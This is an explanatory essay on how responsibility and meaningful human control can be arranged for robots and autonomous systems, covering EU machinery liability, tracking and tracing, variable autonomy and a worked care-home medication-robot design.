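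In the EU, such a slow vehicle would probably count as machinery rather than a car. The 2026 text of the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines with a remote supervisor. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and alert her to any danger that requires her to step in. If the alert were too faint to hear over the other vehicles' alerts, the manufacturer would be responsible for that.

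The regulation also requires the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders. A machine that works outside an enclosed zone must be able to detect people who might be in danger. A vehicle that drove into Leo because Maya didn't respond would probably not have met these requirements, however clear the alert was. The organisation that put her in charge of four vehicles might also be at fault, but the Commission's new requirements will partly determine how much more it must do for her. Leo would not receive compensation under any of these oversight rules.

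His best chance of compensation in the EU would be a claim against the producer. If he could show that the vehicle broke the Machinery Regulation, the court would presume that it was defective. Maya's mistake would not reduce what the producer owed him, although the producer might recover some of the money from her employer afterwards. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, Tesla was liable for only a third of the victims' losses because the jury assigned the rest of the fault to the driver.

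Leo's claim against the producer would fail if the vehicle was not defective. Suppose it had stopped safely, but Maya had glanced at a clear picture of him and told it to drive on. Her carelessness would then be the main cause, and he would have to claim against her or her employer. Lawyers could still argue that a safe vehicle would have detected Leo and refused her instruction. Courts have not yet settled how much protection from a supervisor's mistakes people are entitled to expect.

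### Does a duty of oversight protect the company?

A company could use the law's demand for a human overseer to protect itself, by giving Maya more vehicles than anyone could watch and blaming her whenever one hit somebody. That would make her a moral crumple zone that the law had required. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a related complaint, that too many people see oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it. Article 14's stop button might even add to the human's blame, as a manual mode did in Arnestad and colleagues' experiments.

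The European rules place their main duties on companies. A manufacturer has to make oversight possible, and an organisation using a high-risk system has to choose someone able to oversee it. If Maya had too many vehicles to watch, that is evidence against whoever assigned them to her. The Machinery Regulation also stops a manufacturer from relying on her for every safety function. Her mistake doesn't reduce what the producer of a defective vehicle owes Leo, so the producer gains much less by blaming her.

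This is a good answer to the claim that oversight duties necessarily protect companies, but companies and regulators could still apply the duties in a way that does. An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists and that a rota names a supervisor, but finding out whether she could press the button in time takes an experiment. Telling her about automation bias may do little to prevent it, since even experienced radiologists are prone to it. If regulators accept the button and the rota as proof of effective oversight, the company will get its certificate even though Maya will still be blamed when something goes wrong.

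The UK's definition of autonomous travel partly avoids this problem. A company can't have a vehicle recognised as self-driving if its safety depends on someone watching and ready to intervene at once. But vehicles that need such a person fall outside the new scheme. That person therefore doesn't get the immunity the scheme gives to users-in-charge, and the law can still treat them as the driver when the machine fails.

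## How can control be arranged so that someone can fairly answer for the robot?

A supervisor who is listed on a rota and has a stop button may still be unable to control the robot, even if the arrangement satisfies an inspector. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments call the control that such a supervisor lacks "meaningful human control". The phrase won wide support before anyone had explained in detail what such control required.

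*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known explanation. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from a philosophical theory about when people control their own actions.

### Tracking and tracing

Tracking means that the robot responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It has to detect the relevant facts and change its behaviour when those facts give people a reason to want something different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so the program learned to look for snow and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

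The care robot that walked Ruth to dinner had a similar fault. It did what the staff wanted as long as residents were steady on their feet. The staff would have wanted it to wait for a dizzy resident, but it didn't respond to dizziness, so it failed the tracking condition.

Tracing concerns the people who design or use the robot. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her earlier decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to groups. At least one of the robot's designers or users must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for it.

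The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing requirement. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one part, so there is a responsibility gap. The care home may have had the same problem if the engineers relied on Amir, the nurse at the screens, to watch the robot, since he didn't know that its pace had changed.

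### Why nobody has to hold the controls

Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot or even watch it. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track can meet both. The barriers keep people out of its way, so it has few reasons to respond to, and a safety manager can understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest giving separate lanes to cars that can't deal safely with cyclists.

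They also discuss Roorda's view that a commander can control an autonomous weapon through planning. Roorda thinks that if she follows NATO's targeting procedures, she will send it only where it will do what she intends. They agree that control can work at this distance, but doubt that following current procedures is enough. The commander would have to judge whether civilians might be present, whether an enemy could tamper with the software, and whether her staff could switch the weapon off in time, and a rule requiring her to consider these questions doesn't ensure that she can answer them.

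A person with a stop button, however, may satisfy neither condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a description of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Amir couldn't press his button in time, so the robot could not respond to his reasons when it mattered. He also didn't know enough about the robot to meet the tracing condition.

They think that people in Amir's position should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. This is reasonable for an airline pilot, who can refuse to fly. A nurse who arrives for a shift and finds eight screens may have much less choice, so the manager should check instead.

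A robot can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, because she doesn't care about the difference, the weapon's behavior tracks her reasons and traces back to her. The attack is a crime, and she is clearly responsible for it.

### Changing who controls what

A fixed division of control may suit one situation and fail in another. For example, a rescue robot that someone steers over a wireless link has to act for itself when the link fails. Roboticists use the term "variable autonomy" when a robot's autonomy changes while it works, in response to its situation. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on the subject and found that designs differ in who may start a change, which functions it affects, how much the designers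 decide in advance, and what triggers it.

Four of their 11 guidelines deal with these choices:

- **Who starts a change.** Designers should decide whether the person, the robot or either may do so, depending on the setting.
- **Which functions change hands.** People should be able to take over particular functions, instead of moving the whole robot up or down a scale.
- **How much to settle in advance.** Fixed changes make a robot predictable but rigid. Changes made on the spot let it adapt, but they may hand control to somebody who isn't ready.
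- **What triggers a change.** A robot that watches people for signs of stress or confusion may collect private information, so designers should choose its triggers with care.

The other seven guidelines are about how to develop such robots. Researchers should choose a set of ethical principles, decide what the robot is for beyond efficiency, identify everyone it affects and assess the ethical risks. They should then recruit participants who resemble those people, plan the study with them, and combine established measures with interviews.

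The papers in the review show why Reinmund and colleagues spelled out these steps. Most experiments took place in simulations or other artificial settings. The participants were mainly students or members of the research team, and they always played the operator, never a passenger or bystander. In one simulated study, navigation went better when either the person or the robot could change the level of autonomy than when only the person could. That result is useful for judging efficiency, but it is little evidence of how a care home resident would fare.

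In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) propose variable autonomy as a way to achieve meaningful human control. They argue that control can't be transferred safely unless designers have already decided who may transfer control of what, to whom, when and why. Each person also needs enough information to recognise when to act. Designers who answer these questions before anyone uses the system therefore do much of what is needed to make people accountable for it.

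Their main example is the Apple Card, a credit card that used a lending system supplied by the bank Goldman Sachs. Some women received much lower credit limits than their husbands, and staff could tell them only that an algorithm had decided. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the poor explanations and the handling of complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy would have required someone able to examine a decision and take it over. But an ordinary appeals office with access to the records could have done that too. The benefit of their proposal comes from assigning somebody the job, which doesn't require a system with variable autonomy.

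People may also feel less responsible under some divisions of work than others. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) tested three designs that gave a software agent different amounts of autonomy. Experienced ambulance nurses played the doctor in a simulated pandemic and, with the agent's help, sent patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home when there weren't enough resources for everyone. The nurses felt in control when they quickly saw the consequences of their decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later.

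This small exploratory study asked how people felt, so it doesn't show how much control they had. But it reveals a problem with control through planning, because someone who sets a robot's rules may not feel responsible for what it does days later, and tracing depends on her recognising that she is. The nurses also made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they called them useful afterwards. A designer therefore can't assume that a busy supervisor knows something just because it was on her screen.

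### Observing, predicting and directing

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who had criticised the idea of "autonomous systems", also helped develop a method for designing robots that work closely with people. The method, described in *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), starts from how the person and the robot depend on each other. Each must be able to observe what matters about the other's state, predict what the other will do, and direct the other when necessary.

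The designers break a job into steps and list what each step requires. They then use colours to grade how well each party could do the step alone and how much the other could help. Suppose a robot can avoid obstacles but can't always tell whether it could drive through one, such as tall grass. A person could help if she could see the obstacle, knew that the robot would wait for her answer, and had a way to give it. The designers use these needs to decide what to build. They don't try to share as much information as possible, because too much can be as harmful as too little.

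Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose. Commands and video were delayed by at least half a second. Johnson's team came first out of 26, with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

The hose task shows what the method added. The team first wrote a script that made the robot grasp and lift the hose without stopping. It often failed because the robot couldn't check its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team rewrote the script so that the operator could preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it. Over five runs, they used about 50 scripts, and a person intervened in half of the scripts. Eight still failed, but the team recovered every time.

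The contest was demanding, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, and Johnson's team may have won partly because its engineers were better. The team's operator also had only one robot to look after. The result is good evidence that people can rescue a robot when designers have planned for this, but it doesn't show that one nurse could do the same for eight.

### Someone who can explain, apologise and repair

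Meaningful human control is mostly about what people can do before and during an accident. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, pays more attention to what the injured person needs afterwards. Parks draws on care ethics, which starts from the fact that everyone depends on other people for part of their life. Parks considers it a further wrong if a machine's decision leaves no recognisable person who can explain it, apologise and repair the harm, even if the machine makes people safer overall.

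Parks takes four questions from the political theorist Joan Tronto: who notices a need, who takes responsibility for it, whether they are competent to meet it, and whether the person receiving care can say how it went. A robot called QT, which therapists use with autistic children, does well on all four. The therapist stays in the room, answers for the session and changes the robot's behaviour if the child looks bored. A companion robot sold directly to a lonely adult may do badly, because nobody may notice if the owner becomes lonelier.

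Parks proposes a "Care-Impact Assessment" to make companies consider this before a product goes on sale. They would have to identify everyone whose work supports the robot, say who will answer for harm, and explain how they would change or withdraw the product. Parks also suggests imagining the robot gone and asking whether people could still provide the care, even if more slowly. This is a good test for a care home that is tempted to dismiss its nurses, but it seems too strict for someone who lives alone and had no carer before the robot.

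The care-centred account is weaker on blame. Parks writes that nobody was in a position to recognise and meet Elaine Herzberg's need when the Uber test car approached her in Tempe. But if the driver had been watching the road, she would have had time to respond. A spokesperson can also apologise without having had control over anything. The account is most helpful when nobody is to blame, because an injured person still needs an explanation and practical help.

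### A medication robot in a care home

One design can combine these ideas. Suppose Tom, who has Parkinson's disease, has moved into Ruth's care home. His first tablets are due at 8 a.m., and his doctor says he must have them by 8:30. The home's robots can work in three modes. In the first, a robot reminds Tom to take tablets that he keeps himself. In the second, it brings a sealed packet, checks his wristband and unlocks the packet. In the third, it keeps the packet locked and calls a nurse, who gives him the tablets.

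The robot may switch itself to the third mode, but only a nurse may switch it back. It must call her if the packet doesn't match the prescription, if Tom seems confused, or if he hasn't taken the tablets by ten past eight. The home also decides in advance that a nurse will bring any new medicine for the first three days, so she can see how the resident reacts. The home can then set the robots that walk residents to dinner to wait longer for that person, which would have helped Ruth.

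| Person | Power over the mode | Needs to know | Time to act | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Can refuse tablets or ask for a nurse at any time | What the robot records and who sees it | Until 8:10, when a nurse comes to ask | His own informed refusal |
| Nurse | Can take over at any time; alone can restore delivery | Why the robot stopped, the current prescription, the time left | 10 minutes to accept a call; until 8:30 to give the tablets | Careless checks, or ignoring a call she could have answered |
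| Manager | Decides which residents may use each mode | Every late dose and missed call | Reviews them weekly | Staffing, training and ignoring a pattern |
| Manufacturer | None | Faults and how the home uses the robot | Must warn the home before an update | Faulty checks and undisclosed changes |

If the first nurse doesn't accept a call within ten minutes, the robot calls a second. Even if the first call came at ten past eight, the second nurse still has ten minutes, so nobody has to react in half a second. When there is doubt, keeping the packet locked is safe for a short time but not for the whole morning, because a late dose can leave Tom too stiff to walk. The design therefore has to specify a deadline as well as a way to stop.

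Suppose Tom's doctor halves his dose on Monday, and on Tuesday the robot finds that the label on the packet still gives the old dose. It stops and shows the nurse both doses. If she lets the delivery continue without reading them and Tom takes too much, she is to blame. If she never answers because she is dealing with four other calls, the manager has to explain why so few nurses were on duty. If the pharmacy put the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled packet, neither the robot nor the nurse could easily have known, and the pharmacy answers for the mistake.

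Tom may also react badly to the right tablets even when everyone has been careful, and then nobody deserves blame. The manager should still tell him what happened, say sorry and make sure he gets treatment, so the home should give her that job before anything goes wrong.

### Is the concept too vague?

Tracking requires a robot to respond sufficiently well to the relevant reasons, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and what counts as sufficient. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and expect the standard to vary, so that a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

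The word "reasons" has a deeper ambiguity, which Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A reason can be what moves somebody to act, such as the manager's wish to serve dinner on time, or a fact that counts in favour of an action, such as Ruth's dizziness. According to Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Veluwenkamp argues that such facts can't tell us who is responsible, because they are reasons for everybody, so tracing alone should settle that question. This seems right. Ruth's dizziness was a reason for the robot to wait, whoever was in charge. Tracking can therefore help us judge how the robot should have behaved, while tracing helps us decide who should answer for it.

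Measurement is a more practical problem. Verhagen and colleagues consider a firefighting robot that leaves morally sensitive decisions to its operator, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to save a victim. If the robot fails to recognise that a decision is sensitive, the operator has to notice and step in. If the robot overlooks 20 such decisions in training exercises and the operator catches 15, her hit rate is 75 per cent.

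Five experts who were asked about this idea agreed that an operator who misses decisions because she is overloaded lacks meaningful control. They saw control as a matter of degree. They liked a method that scores how well each person understands the robot and their own responsibility for it, but they didn't want a pass mark. Two of them thought needless interventions mattered much less than missed ones. That is true of a single decision, but an operator who intervened every time, though she would never miss a necessary intervention, would soon have no attention left for the fire.

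All five participants had published on meaningful human control, so their discussion is not an independent test of the concept, and no firefighters took part. The discussion does suggest how to make the concept less vague. A care home can't measure "meaningful control" as a whole, but it can hold drills and record how often a nurse reaches the resident in time.

### Does shifting control blur responsibility?

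If control keeps changing hands, two people may each think the other has it. After an accident, each can blame the other, or both can blame the robot. This is a serious objection to designs that let control shift gradually and unnoticed, as can happen when software blends a person's commands with its own.

In the medication design, control changes in clear steps. The robot stays locked until a particular nurse accepts the call, and she has to confirm before it can deliver again. Reinmund and colleagues are also exploring an "ethical black box", which, like an aircraft's flight recorder, would record what a robot sensed, what it did and its internal state. This record could show who had control at 8:12. It should also include what the nurse saw on her screen and how many other calls she had, because otherwise it will make her look more capable than she was.

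A clear boundary doesn't help if the person can't act when the robot reaches it. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, the engineer David Abbink explains how designers could define when a human must take over. His example is a car that drives itself on the motorway until a motorcyclist suddenly crosses in front of it. But drivers typically need a few seconds to take over, so the car should handle this hazard itself. Methnani and colleagues acknowledge that a person may never respond to a request to take over, and that designers must allow for this.

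### What good control costs

Close supervision can use up the time that a robot was supposed to save, as Matthias warned. Suppose the home's robots give 120 doses a day, which would take nurses six hours at three minutes a dose. If the robots call for help with 5 per cent of doses and each call takes ten minutes, the nurses spend an hour a day on calls. If the robots call for help with 30 per cent, the calls take six hours and the home saves no time.

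The average also doesn't show the load at the busiest time of day. Suppose 40 of the doses are due at eight and must be given by half past. The robots will make two calls on an average morning, and one nurse can deal with three in time if they all come at eight. But if the calls are independent, there will be more than three about one morning a week, and somebody's tablets will be late. A second nurse for that half-hour would reduce this to about once a year, and the home would still save four and a half hours a day.

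Planning for human help can also reduce the work needed to build a robot. Johnson's team didn't write software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do that easily and more reliably. They spent the time making the robot easier for the operator to work with.

Good control will sometimes cost more than a robot saves. A manager might find that the medication robots are worth buying only if she does without the second nurse. Her calculation then leaves out the harm to Tom, who gets his tablets late, and to the first nurse, who gets the blame. The manager could use the robots only for reminders, or wait for a model that needs less help.
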